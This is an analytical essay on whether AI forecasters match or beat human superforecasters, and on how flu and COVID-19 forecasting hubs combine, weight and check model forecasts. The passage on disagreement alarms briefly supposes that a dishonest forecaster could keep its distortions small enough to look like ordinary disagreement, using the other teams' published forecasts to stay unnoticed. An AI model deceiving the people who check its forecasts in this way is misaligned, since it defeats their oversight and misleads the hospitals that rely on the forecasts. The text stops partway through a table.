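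Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup, in which people and bots compete individually on about 50 questions. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten called this a statistical dead heat. Partway through the summer Cup, only four of the spring's top ten, two people and two bots, were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. Rankings that measured mainly skill would not change that much in a few months.

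In July, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. On 20 August, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of the best person, Ben Shindel, with 621. Bots held five of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports these standings, which were not final. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now thought they were close, but he still compared the Cups to exhibition matches.

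By November Alexander was citing the Cup as one of the contests in which AI forecasters equal or beat top human forecasters. The autumn Cup will add to the evidence soon, since Metaculus (2026) lists it as ending on 1 January 2027. But each season has only about 50 questions, which is too few for a single Cup to separate forecasters who are nearly equal.

### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first publicly named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

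Finding two forecasters "indistinguishable" is weak evidence that they are equally good, because any two forecasters will look indistinguishable in a small enough contest. To show that two are about equal, testers should choose a margin in advance, such as 0.01 on the Brier score, and collect enough data to rule out any larger difference. The Institute noted that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead, but it didn't claim to have run such a test.

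Good Judgment raises the strongest objections, which are about how the human forecasts were collected. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, largely alone and with little chance to update, whereas Good Judgment says its own forecasters normally work in teams and revise their estimates. It cites randomised research in which teams forecast more accurately than individuals. If the same is true here, ForecastBench understates what superforecasters can do, and the AI systems have matched them only when they were performing below their best.

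The newer systems and the superforecasters also had no questions in common. Hatch quotes the Institute's confirmation of this in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. He wants both sides to answer the same questions at the same time, with the same information and scoring.

ForecastBench tries to compensate by subtracting the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due from each forecaster's score on a market question, so forecasters get no credit for being given easy questions. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) tested whether the human forecasters had still drawn a more favourable mix of questions, and found that they had not. Correcting for the mix improved the superforecasters' result by only 0.0006.

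The adjustment may be fair on average, but it doesn't make up for the small number of human forecasts. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. Their Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's, and Cassi's was 0.0220 better on a separate set of questions, which gives Cassi an apparent lead of 0.0047. The confidence intervals that Dominus gives imply that the true difference could be anything from about 0.03 in Cassi's favour to about 0.02 in the superforecasters'. If both sides' margins over the market vary from question to question as much as the superforecasters' did, confirming a lead of 0.0047 would take roughly 3,000 market questions on each side.

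FutureEval addresses several of these complaints. Its people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season, and the professionals could talk to one another. In July Good Judgment cited it approvingly because the professionals had led every tournament "by a large margin". The spring and summer results, published later, no longer support that claim. Hatch's remaining reply is that Metaculus professionals are not superforecasters, who qualify through a separate process and work in teams. This may be true, but it would take a contest between the two groups to show that these differences matter.

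A new human baseline will have its own problem, because top forecasters already use AI for research, as de Neufville notes. The Institute could forbid this, but it would then be measuring people with fewer tools than they normally use. If it allows AI, the contest compares one AI-assisted forecaster with another.

### Copying the price

On ForecastBench, each market question comes with a recent market price. Good Judgment complained that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

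ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which higher is better and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 50. Dominus calculated that just repeating the supplied price would have scored about 70.9 in August 2026. Three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard scored no better. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

ForecastBench also runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the market price. They typically score 68.1 when given the price, which is worse than copying the price exactly, and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Nearly all of these models' apparent skill on market questions therefore comes from the price.

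People saw the prices too, and one superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters should often agree. It matters more whether a forecaster improves on the price. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market, while none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The test was demanding because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due. The price supplied with the question was ten days older and less accurate.

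Without the correction, two entries, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017), beat the market. Chance alone could produce about two such results among so many entries. Dominus argues that these two should be judged separately because others had named them before the analysis. The argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the obvious human group to test, but less so for Cassi's system, which the Institute had singled out because it was leading the same leaderboard.

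Good Judgment contrasts the AI in the *Financial Times* test with superforecasters, who it says have consistently beaten the market on US interest-rate decisions. In September 2025 the superforecasters were at 100% for a cut, and the market was in the low 90s. If the market was at 93%, the superforecasters' Brier score was better than the market's by 0.0049. Without a cut, it would have been worse by 0.135, cancelling about 28 such wins. The Federal Reserve makes about eight scheduled decisions a year, and the test went back only to November 2024, so even a perfect record over that period would be weak evidence that the extra confidence was justified.

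### Have people reached the limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a tie in 2026, since they think people are too close to the limit for AI to outperform them meaningfully in geopolitics. But a tie would also occur if AI were passing the human level on its way to becoming much better. Astral Codex Ten proposes watching whether AI stops improving near the level of the best people, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, or keeps improving, which would refute it. In July, Alexander expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

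That may be optimistic if the eventual lead is modest. In the earlier example of a government that may fall, the perfect forecaster's expected lead over a good human was only 0.0025, and a contest would need about 2,600 such questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. An AI could therefore forecast as well as possible and still look tied with people in every contest now running. A bot team with a 20-point lead would be easy to spot, since the professionals' lead of that size in 2025 was clear after 93 questions.

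Both sides would have to agree on what "meaningfully" means before seeing the result. The bots' true lead in the spring 2026 tournament was unlikely to be more than about 2.4 points. If Narayanan and Kapoor regard anything smaller as meaningless, the spring result supports their view of that season's bots. The summer result has a wider interval and can't rule out a lead of 5 points. Both tournaments also mix geopolitics with business, sport, climate and other subjects, and have too few geopolitical questions to test separately.

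Other evidence suggests there is still room for improvement. If both FutureEval teams had reached the limit, their forecasts would have been almost identical, but they often disagreed. The disagreement may have had little effect on their expected scores, though. If an event has a 50% chance and one team says 50% while the other says 59%, their scores on that question will differ by 17 to 20 points, about the typical gap in spring, but the team that said 50% will lead by less than 2 points on average. The possible improvement could still be larger than such gaps imply, because both teams may have lacked the same information.

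On their 57 market questions, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, about 17% better than the market's 0.100. This suggests that prediction markets were probably not at the limit, although with so few questions the true improvement could be as small as 2%. The result is weak evidence against Reeves's argument that the limit is close, which relied on markets beating simple models only slightly.

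Google's model finished ahead of CDC's ensemble for flu, which suggests that the best human-built combination of models had not reached the limit of how well flu can be forecast. One season provides far fewer independent forecasts than it appears to, so the lead could be partly luck. Google finished first for COVID-19 and RSV as well, which makes luck less plausible. If ten equally good models had entered all three hubs and the diseases were independent, the chance that one of them would win all three would be 1 in 100. The real chance is higher, because the diseases spread in the same winter, are reported through the same system and are often forecast with the same method.

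Even if the lead in flu forecasting were certain, it would be little evidence about forecasting geopolitics. Flu forecasters get new numbers every week on a process that repeats every winter, and a program can test thousands of ideas against past seasons. Nobody has comparable data on coups or treaties. The flu result does weaken the broader idea that human forecasters are near the limit of accuracy wherever events are partly random, since flu is partly random too.

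## Can other models serve as a check?

A hospital that uses Google's flu forecast can also see forecasts from dozens of other teams. Those forecasts may all be less accurate on average than Google's, but they could still help in two ways. Averaging them with Google's might give a better forecast than Google's alone. And if Google's forecast differs sharply from all the others, that might be a sign that something has gone wrong. Hubs have studied averaging for years, and their archives also contain some informative cases of the second use.

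### How hubs combine forecasts

A hub combines forecasts one quantile at a time. For example, the ensemble's 97.5% value for Ohio next week is the mean or median of all the models' 97.5% values. If three models give 300, 340 and 2,000 admissions, the mean is 880 and the median is 340.

A hub can count every model equally, or it can train the ensemble by giving more weight to models that have done well recently. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested both approaches at the US COVID-19 hub. They calculated the weights from each model's relative WIS over the previous weeks:

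weight of a model = exp(−θ × its relative WIS) / (the sum of exp(−θ × relative WIS) over all models)

The number θ controls how strongly the ensemble favours models with good records. At zero, every model gets the same weight. At 5, a model with a relative WIS of 0.6 gets about seven times the weight of one that only matches the baseline. Each week, the hub set θ to the value that would have worked best recently.

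Combining by quantile can hide disagreement between models, which matters to anyone using an ensemble as a check. Suppose one model's 95% interval is 90–110 admissions and another's is 290–310. Averaging the endpoints gives 190–210, which is just as narrow but overlaps neither model's interval. A hub could instead pool the two distributions, which would give a range from about 90 to 310. Ray and colleagues note that pooling would show more uncertainty when models disagree, but that extreme forecasts would also affect it more.

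### How well ensembles have done

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* reports that the hub's ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.61 for US deaths from April 2020 to October 2021, while the best single model scored 0.63. The ensemble was also the only model that beat the baseline in every location, and its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes.

Yet the ensemble made the single best forecast less often than any other model. A median lies in the middle of the forecasts, so on any given question some model is usually closer to the outcome. The ensemble came first overall because it was rarely far off, while the other models varied between very good and very bad forecasts. It was the only model to rank in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts.

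Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, found much the same in 32 countries. They collected forecasts from 48 models between March 2021 and March 2022 and compared 29 of them with the ensemble. They scored each model separately for each country, target and number of weeks ahead. The ensemble beat 91% of the models' scores for deaths and 83% for cases. But for cases two weeks ahead, it beat every available model in only 12 of the 32 countries.

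Flu ensembles have also been dependable, though they haven't usually ranked first. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reports that CDC's ensemble was among the top performers every year. It ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. It ranked seventh in the season that Google won. The rankings of individual models varied more. Statistical models generally did better than machine-learning models and models of how infection spreads when teams forecast flu-like illness, but not consistently after the target changed to hospital admissions. Teams that had taken part for more years tended to be more accurate.

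In Europe, the RespiCast ensemble beat both the baseline and the individual models in most countries and forecasting rounds over two winters. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* also reports that the ensemble's prediction intervals tended to be too narrow, and that the ensemble did relatively worse in some weeks, probably in part because fewer teams had submitted forecasts.

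An ensemble is therefore a good standard for judging a new forecaster. There is little reason to call a model superhuman if it can't beat the ensemble over a season. But matching the ensemble on a single forecast doesn't show that a model is good, because the best forecast is often noticeably more accurate than the ensemble's.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

CDC's current flu ensemble uses an unweighted median, which gives the worst model the same weight as the best. That seems wasteful, and CDC once preferred a weighted ensemble. A group of its forecasters combined 21 forecasting systems and weighted them by past performance. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S* reports that CDC adopted this method as its main forecast for the 2018–19 season.

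Two problems made it difficult to weight forecasts at the US COVID-19 hub. First, teams sometimes submitted forecasts that bore little relation to the data, because of software errors, wrong assumptions or faulty figures. In February 2021, for example, Ohio reported a large spike in deaths, and a few days later the data's compilers spread those deaths over earlier weeks. Some models treated the spike as real, and their forecasts were wildly different from the others. The hub had already switched from the mean to the median in July 2020 because forecasts like these can distort a mean.

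The European results show how much difference the median made. The table gives the error of four kinds of ensemble relative to the baseline's.

| Ensemble | Deaths, 1 week ahead | Deaths, 4 weeks ahead | Cases, 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean, equal weights | 1.81 | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| Mean, trained weights | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.07 |
| Median, equal weights | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Median, trained weights | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

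Training made the mean much better at forecasting deaths one week ahead, presumably by giving little weight to models that had produced absurd forecasts. It didn't improve the median, which was already protected from such forecasts.

The other problem was that accurate models didn't stay accurate. Ray and colleagues developed their trained ensembles on forecasts up to April 2021, and in that period training improved accuracy for both cases and deaths. They then stopped changing their methods and tested them on new forecasts until March 2022. Training still improved forecasts of deaths but made forecasts of cases worse.

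Deaths follow cases by some weeks, so a model that uses case data can predict a turn in deaths, and a few models did this consistently. Cases have no such early signal. The models with the best recent record on cases had often just continued the latest trend, which works only until the trend changes. When Ray and colleagues calculated the best weights for each week in hindsight, one week's weights only weakly predicted the next week's.

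The hub later limited any single model to 30% of the weight, which would have considerably improved past forecasts of cases. But the hub set this limit with hindsight, and Ray and colleagues advise caution about that choice.

Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, repeated the comparison for flu admissions. They tried six trained ensembles, each using either a mean or a median and records from the last two, four or six weeks. The table gives each one's WIS for national admissions relative to CDC's unweighted median, so a value below 1 means the trained ensemble did better.

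| Trained ensemble | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In each season at least one of the six trained ensembles beat the unweighted median, but none beat it in all three. The best one in 2024–25 had more than twice the unweighted median's error in 2022–23. With six versions to choose from, one would often come out ahead by luck, so a season's best result is weak evidence about which to use next. Training did better at state level, where the two-week median beat the unweighted one in all three seasons, by 13%, 3% and 4%. Frutos and colleagues still suggest keeping the unweighted median until a trained version proves consistent.

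Hubs have had mixed results when weighting models by a few weeks or months of past scores, and giving Google's model most of the weight after one winning season would be an extreme version of that approach. A longer record of steady leads would justify giving a leading AI more weight, as it did for the best models of COVID-19 deaths.

### Why twenty models may be worth little more than one

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. Correlation therefore limits the value of extra models, just as it limits the value of extra scores. Suppose N models are equally good, each model's error has variance s², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

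variance of the average error = (N × s² + N(N − 1) × r × s²) / N² = s² (r + (1 − r)/N)

Adding models shrinks only the second term, so r, the part of the error that the models share, remains. The table gives the variance as a fraction of a single model's variance.

| Number of models | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
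| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

With a correlation of 0.2, averaging 20 models cuts the typical error, the square root of the variance, by about half. With a correlation of 0.8, it cuts the typical error by only 10%. The formula also assumes that the models are right on average. If they are all 15% too low, their average will be 15% too low however many there are.

Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, measured the correlations between the errors of models that forecast COVID-19 cases one week ahead. The average was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three groups with similar errors, the correlation within a group was 0.82, and with four groups it was 0.91. They concluded that the hub had a few families of models rather than dozens of independent ones.

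Of the 28 models in the evaluation of COVID-19 deaths, 24 used reported cases as an input, so a fault in the case data could make all 24 err together. Dudley and Eisenberg also blame shared errors on the way teams and hubs reward accuracy. A team that improves its own score by copying a successful method may add nothing to the ensemble. They point out that the ensemble for deaths was only 1% more accurate than the best single model, though that figure compares the errors of the medians. The gain was about 3% on the WIS.

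A correlation of 0.6 would also explain why a hub needs only a few models. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance of COVID-19 forecasts*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) built ensembles of every possible size from models for five European countries. Accuracy usually improved most between two and four models, then levelled off or improved slowly. In the table's middle column, four models achieve three-quarters of the possible improvement.

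But Becker and colleagues found no clear benefit from diversity, which Dudley and Eisenberg want hubs to encourage. Ensembles that mixed different types of model did about as well as ensembles of a single type. Ensembles whose members' forecasts differed more did no better either.

An old identity helps to reconcile the two findings. For any one yes-or-no question,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

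If one model forecasts 60%, another forecasts 80% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 10 points from their average, so the spread term is 0.01. The average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, which is the average error minus the spread term. Disagreement therefore helps only if the individual models remain as accurate. A model that disagrees because it is inaccurate increases both the average error and the spread, so the ensemble may not improve.

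*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tests five language models that were about equally accurate. Aitchison and colleagues gave each model the same tools and searched for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used four different models. Dropping Grok 4 lowered the score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100, although Grok 4 ranked only third on its own. Dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it, and they give no confidence intervals, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

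### If the forecasters share one AI

Teams at a hub can increasingly let a language model write their forecasting program, and people who answer questions about world events can ask one for its opinion. If most of them relied on the same language model, a hub could list forty teams but have only a handful of independent forecasts.

The median would offer no protection. A few extreme forecasts barely move it, but a group of similar forecasts determines it if they make up more than half the entries. In a round with 38 forecasts, 20 near-identical ones are enough to set the ensemble's forecast, whatever the other 18 are. Agreement among the 20 would also look like strong support for their forecast. Hubs could reduce the problem by grouping similar models and counting each group once. Ray and colleagues raise this idea, as do Dudley and Eisenberg.

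Using models from different companies may help less than people expect. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three amounted to a single oracle with some noise.

The correlation between forecasters' errors overstates how much they share mistakes, because part of it comes from the outcomes themselves. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters scatter independently around 50%, typically missing by 15 points. Both forecasts will be too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't, so their errors will have a correlation of about 0.92 even though the forecasters share no mistake.

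Spiro's scores allow a rough correction for this. The Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, so luck can account for at most about 0.084 of the models' average score of 0.175. After subtracting that, the correlation between the models' errors is still about 0.5. The models therefore did share mistakes, or at least lacked the same information, since Spiro gave them no access to search. They are also well behind today's models.

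*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The study measured wrong answers, not probability forecasts, but if the pattern carries over, the models closest in ability to a superhuman forecaster would be the most likely to miss its mistakes. The close agreement between two AI systems on Alexander's question about colds is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

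Human forecasts could lose their independence too. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the release of ChatGPT. The community's forecasts moved towards the AI's, but they also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the AI. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and Metaculus users are more skilled than most people who consult a chatbot.

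Teams that use the same AI can still produce different forecasts. The same language model can write them quite different programs, especially if they give it different data or methods. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* describes many programs from a single language model, with a wide range of scores. Hubs could check whether their models make the same mistakes by publishing the correlations between the models' errors, as Dudley and Eisenberg recommend. Giving the models different evidence is one remedy for shared errors. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which agents with separate pieces of evidence revised their forecasts more substantively than agents that had all read the same material. It also reports that discussion improved the forecasts of groups of different models but not of groups of copies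 of the same model.

### Weaker forecasters can still add information

So far, the best forecasters have often missed information that a weaker one included, so averaging the two can improve on both. If a superhuman system already used all the information in the weaker forecasts, averaging would only make its predictions worse. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested averaging with a language-model system from the investment firm Bridgewater. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, the system's Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. A weighted average of the two scored 0.106, better than either. The best mix gave the AI about a third of the weight, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 47%.

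There is a simple condition for when the weaker of two forecasters helps. Treating Brier scores as error variances, it earns some weight if

correlation between the two forecasters' errors < √(better score / weaker score)

Here the limit is √(0.111/0.126), or about 0.94. The weights and scores that Alur and colleagues report imply a correlation of about 0.81, which is high but below the limit. The 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, each at five dates, so they are weaker evidence than 1,610 independent questions would be.

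The limit on correlation falls as the better forecaster's lead grows. If a superhuman AI's Brier score were 0.05 and a good human team's were 0.10, adding the team's forecast to a weighted average could improve on the AI's only if the correlation between their errors was below 0.71. If the AI had made full use of what the team knew, the correlation would equal that limit, and the best weight for the team's forecast would be zero.

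Something like this seems to have happened in another of Bridgewater's tests. On 76 easier market questions from ForecastBench, the AI scored 0.075 and the market scored 0.097. Combining them gave 0.079, slightly worse than the AI alone. The AI's 0.075 matches the score it got when its prompt included the market price. Without the price, it scored 0.085. The AI's forecasts apparently already reflected the information in the market price, so combining the two didn't help.

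A hub can run the same test on any leading model by finding the combination of the model and the ensemble that forecasts best over several seasons. If the ensemble gets some weight in that combination, the other teams' forecasts contain useful information that the model's forecasts lack, even if the model ranks first every year. If the ensemble gets no weight, the other teams are no longer improving the forecast.

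### What a disagreement can reveal

Other models can also be used to raise an alarm, but this has to work on one forecast at a time. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model at the US COVID-19 hub to predict that cases would grow rapidly as the Delta variant spread. It was right, and it had the best relative WIS by a wide margin.

A few weeks later, Delta began to wane, but Karlen-pypm predicted continued growth and had the worst relative WIS of any model. Anyone who dismissed it in July because it disagreed with the other models would have missed the wave, but trusting it more after that success would have led to large errors over the next few weeks. The trained ensemble put too much trust in it in this way, increasing Karlen-pypm's weight just as the model's forecasts were getting worse.

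The same thing happened in the Omicron wave of January 2022. JHUAPL-Bucky, a model from Johns Hopkins, was one of the few to predict the rise in cases, but then overshot near the peak. Its forecasts of deaths up to October 2021 had been 5% worse than the baseline's, so people judging it by that record would have had little reason to trust it.

In both waves, disagreement correctly signalled that something unusual was happening, but it didn't show which side was right. For this reason, Ray and colleagues warn hubs against automatically removing outlying forecasts. A rule that removed the strange Ohio forecasts might also have removed the only correct forecast of the Delta wave.

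For ordinary disagreements, the forecasters' records can be used to decide how much weight each forecast gets. Suppose a strong model's forecasts are typically off by 50 admissions and the ensemble's by 100, and their errors are independent. If the strong model forecasts 900 and the ensemble 800, the best estimate is 880, because the strong model's error variance is a quarter as large and its forecast therefore gets four times the weight. The ensemble's forecast is probably further off, so a manager who switched to it would usually do worse. As the strong model improves, a larger share of the alarms raised by disagreement will be due to the other models' errors.

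With those records, the two forecasts would typically differ by about 110 admissions. If they differ by 500, ordinary error is an unlikely explanation, and the formula no longer applies. The strong model may have a bug or a corrupted input, or it may have detected the start of a wave. Averaging would be a poor response in any of these cases because the truth is probably near one forecast or the other.

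People can sometimes find out whether a forecast rests on an error without waiting for the outcome. In Ohio, an analyst with no forecasting skill could have seen that the extreme forecasts followed a one-week spike and asked the state whether the deaths were recent. For Delta, there was no comparable error to find, and anyone who inspected Karlen-pypm's reasoning in July would still have had to judge whether the growth would come.

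Alur and colleagues tested a version of this investigation on ForecastBench questions. Their system makes ten forecasts of each question, which often differ because each run searches for its own evidence. When a language model picked the forecast it judged best, the Brier score was 0.119, hardly better than using one of the ten at random. Averaging them gave 0.114. A supervising model did slightly better, at 0.1125, by identifying what the ten forecasts disagreed about, searching for evidence on those points, and changing the average only when it was confident.

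The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence. The FluSight ensemble's range for the peak week of the 2025–26 season was far too low. The alarm would have flagged an accurate forecast for that week and missed one that shared the ensemble's error. A dishonest forecaster could also keep each distortion small enough to look like ordinary disagreement, particularly if it could see the other teams' past forecasts, which hubs publish.

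The archives could show how often a given model is more accurate than the ensemble when the two disagree. An evaluator could find every past forecast where the model differed from the ensemble by more than a fixed amount, then count how often the model was closer to the outcome. Because these cases would be selected without regard to the outcome, the count would estimate how likely the model is to be closer the next time it differs by that much. But large differences are rare and tend to occur in the same few weeks, so even a decade of flu seasons may contain only a handful of independent cases.

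## Does a track record hold when conditions change?

Hub forecasters have done worst when hospitals most need a forecast, which is when admissions are about to rise or fall sharply. The better forecasters have mostly continued to outperform the weaker ones, even in hard seasons, but their stated uncertainty has been less reliable. In some weeks, even an ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half the outcomes.

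### Three kinds of change

A familiar epidemic can change direction, a new process can replace the old one, or the data can start to measure something different. Each change affects a track record differently.

Every flu season has turning points, so a forecaster's record over ten seasons covers ten rises and ten peaks. That record contains some evidence of how well the forecaster predicts turning points, though averaging in the calm weeks may hide it.

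A new variant is a harder case because the record may contain nothing like it. COVID-19 variants differed in how fast they spread and how well they escaped earlier immunity, so patterns from one wave could mislead forecasters in the next. Such a change in the process that forecasters are trying to predict is called a regime shift.

Changes in reporting can make a forecast wrong even if the forecaster judged the epidemic correctly. If 60% of hospitals report one week and 90% the next, the count can rise by half with no change in the number of patients. US hospitals did not have to report flu admissions until 2 February 2022, partway through a flu season, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. The requirement lapsed for about six months in 2024, and CDC leaves those months out of its charts. People can check for incomplete reporting without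 forecasting skill, because CDC names the states where too few hospitals reported.

### COVID-19 cases in four phases

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases that 24 teams submitted between August 2020 and December 2021. About 9.4 million of these were for individual counties. All the forecasts covered the same 17 months and the same few waves, so they are much weaker evidence about new variants than one would expect from the total.

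Lopez and colleagues estimated the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, for each state and week. Cases grow when it is above 1. They used these estimates to label each week as rising, peak, falling or low, then compared models' WIS across the four phases. They adjusted for how many weeks ahead each forecast was made and for case counts, since a larger wave produces a larger WIS.

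| Phase | Most models' WIS, relative to the baseline's average | Common errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Worse | Too few cases |
| Peak | Better | A further rise in cases |
| Falling | Worse | Too many cases |
| Low | Better | A further fall in cases |

For nearly every team, coverage of the 95% intervals was highest in the low phase, when hospitals needed forecasts least. Both coverage and WIS were worse for forecasts made four weeks ahead than for those made one week ahead. Over the whole period, only 7 of 22 models beat the baseline for states, and 11 beat it nationally.

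The baseline never predicts a change, yet it beat most teams when cases were rising or falling. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its wider prediction intervals. The teams had more information about the epidemic, but their forecasts were too confident. The hub's ensemble beat the baseline in all four phases, although its intervals were also too narrow.

Some loss of coverage in rising weeks is unavoidable. Evaluators identify these weeks from what happened, so they tend to select weeks that surprised forecasters. Suppose a forecaster's 95% intervals miss exactly 5% of outcomes, a quarter of all weeks are rising weeks, and every miss happens in one of them. The intervals then miss 20% of outcomes in rising weeks, so coverage there is 80%, even though it is 95% overall. But this selection effect can't explain poor coverage over the whole period, and no team's 50% intervals contained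 more than 36% of outcomes for counties, states or the nation.

The ensemble's worst failures came during three waves of infection. In November 2020, at the start of the winter wave, its 95% intervals contained the outcome in fewer than half the states, even one week ahead. Coverage fell below 50% again as the Delta wave grew in the summer of 2021, and again with Omicron that December. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts that month. In the last set it posted, the ensemble had its worst WIS of the whole period, and in most places the outcome was outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

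In these waves, the ensemble and several teams often predicted correctly that cases would probably rise or fall, but underestimated how fast. A hospital could have used such a forecast to judge whether to expect more patients, but could have ended up badly short of beds if it had relied on the forecast to decide how many to open.

Faulty data don't seem to have been the main cause. Lopez and colleagues repeated the analysis without the weeks that states later revised, and again without the 3% of weeks that had unusual spikes or gaps and the weeks just after them. The results hardly changed. But leaving out odd weeks doesn't account for gradual changes such as the spread of home tests, which they acknowledge may also have affected the forecasts.

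LNQ-ens1 combined three machine-learning models, using weights its team set by hand each week. It beat all other forecasts on most measures, and its 95% intervals had close to the right coverage in every phase. But the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before Delta took hold. Anyone who had chosen LNQ-ens1 for its record that month would have lost its forecasts just before the next wave, and we can't know whether it would have kept its lead.

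### Could genetic data give an earlier warning?

Just as case counts help forecasters predict deaths, a new variant's rising share of infections might help them predict cases.

*Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* tests this idea on the COVID-19 pandemic. To imitate the arrival of an unknown disease, it trained models on other respiratory diseases and simulated outbreaks, with no COVID-19 data, and had them forecast US cases from June 2020 to December 2022. At the peak of the first Omicron wave, the models without variant data predicted that cases would stay flat or fall slightly, but cases fell steeply.

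A newer US hub collects real-time estimates of each variant's share of infections. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) evaluates the hub's entries from October 2024 to June 2025. The rules that assign a virus sample to a variant change over time, so evaluators must decide which version of the labels to use before they can tell whether an estimate was right.

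### Two flu seasons compared

The 2021–22 flu season had two modest waves, the second lasting into June. The next season started early and was much steeper, peaking at 26,600 weekly admissions in early December 2022 and falling to about 3,000 by the end of January. The virus was familiar in both seasons, so the comparison mainly tests how forecasters handle unusual timing and speed.

The coverage of the FluSight ensemble's 95% intervals was lower in the steeper season, and lower the further ahead it forecast:

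| Weeks ahead | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 89% | 86% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% |
| 3 | 85% | 79% |
| 4 | 83% | 78% |

Coverage in some weeks was much worse than these averages. One-week coverage never fell below 75% in 2021–22, but it dropped to 29% in late November 2022, so the outcome was outside the interval in about 37 of 52 places. Four-week coverage fell as low as 15% that season.

Yet the ensemble's coverage was at least 90% in more of the steeper season's forecast weeks, 65% compared with 56% the year before. Its misses were concentrated around the surge. A manager who looked only at the season's average would have thought the forecasts were slightly overconfident, when they were mostly sound and occasionally very poor.

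The next table shows relative WIS (lower is better) and 95% interval coverage for the ensemble and five of the models that qualified in both seasons.

| Model | Relative WIS, 2021–22 | Relative WIS, 2022–23 | Coverage, 2021–22 | Coverage, 2022–23 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CMU-TimeSeries | 0.74 | 0.67 | 90% | 87% |
| FluSight ensemble | 0.82 | 0.77 | 86% | 81% |
| PSI-DICE | 0.83 | 0.70 | 82% | 80% |
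| UMass-trends_ensemble | 0.85 | 0.80 | 97% | 89% |
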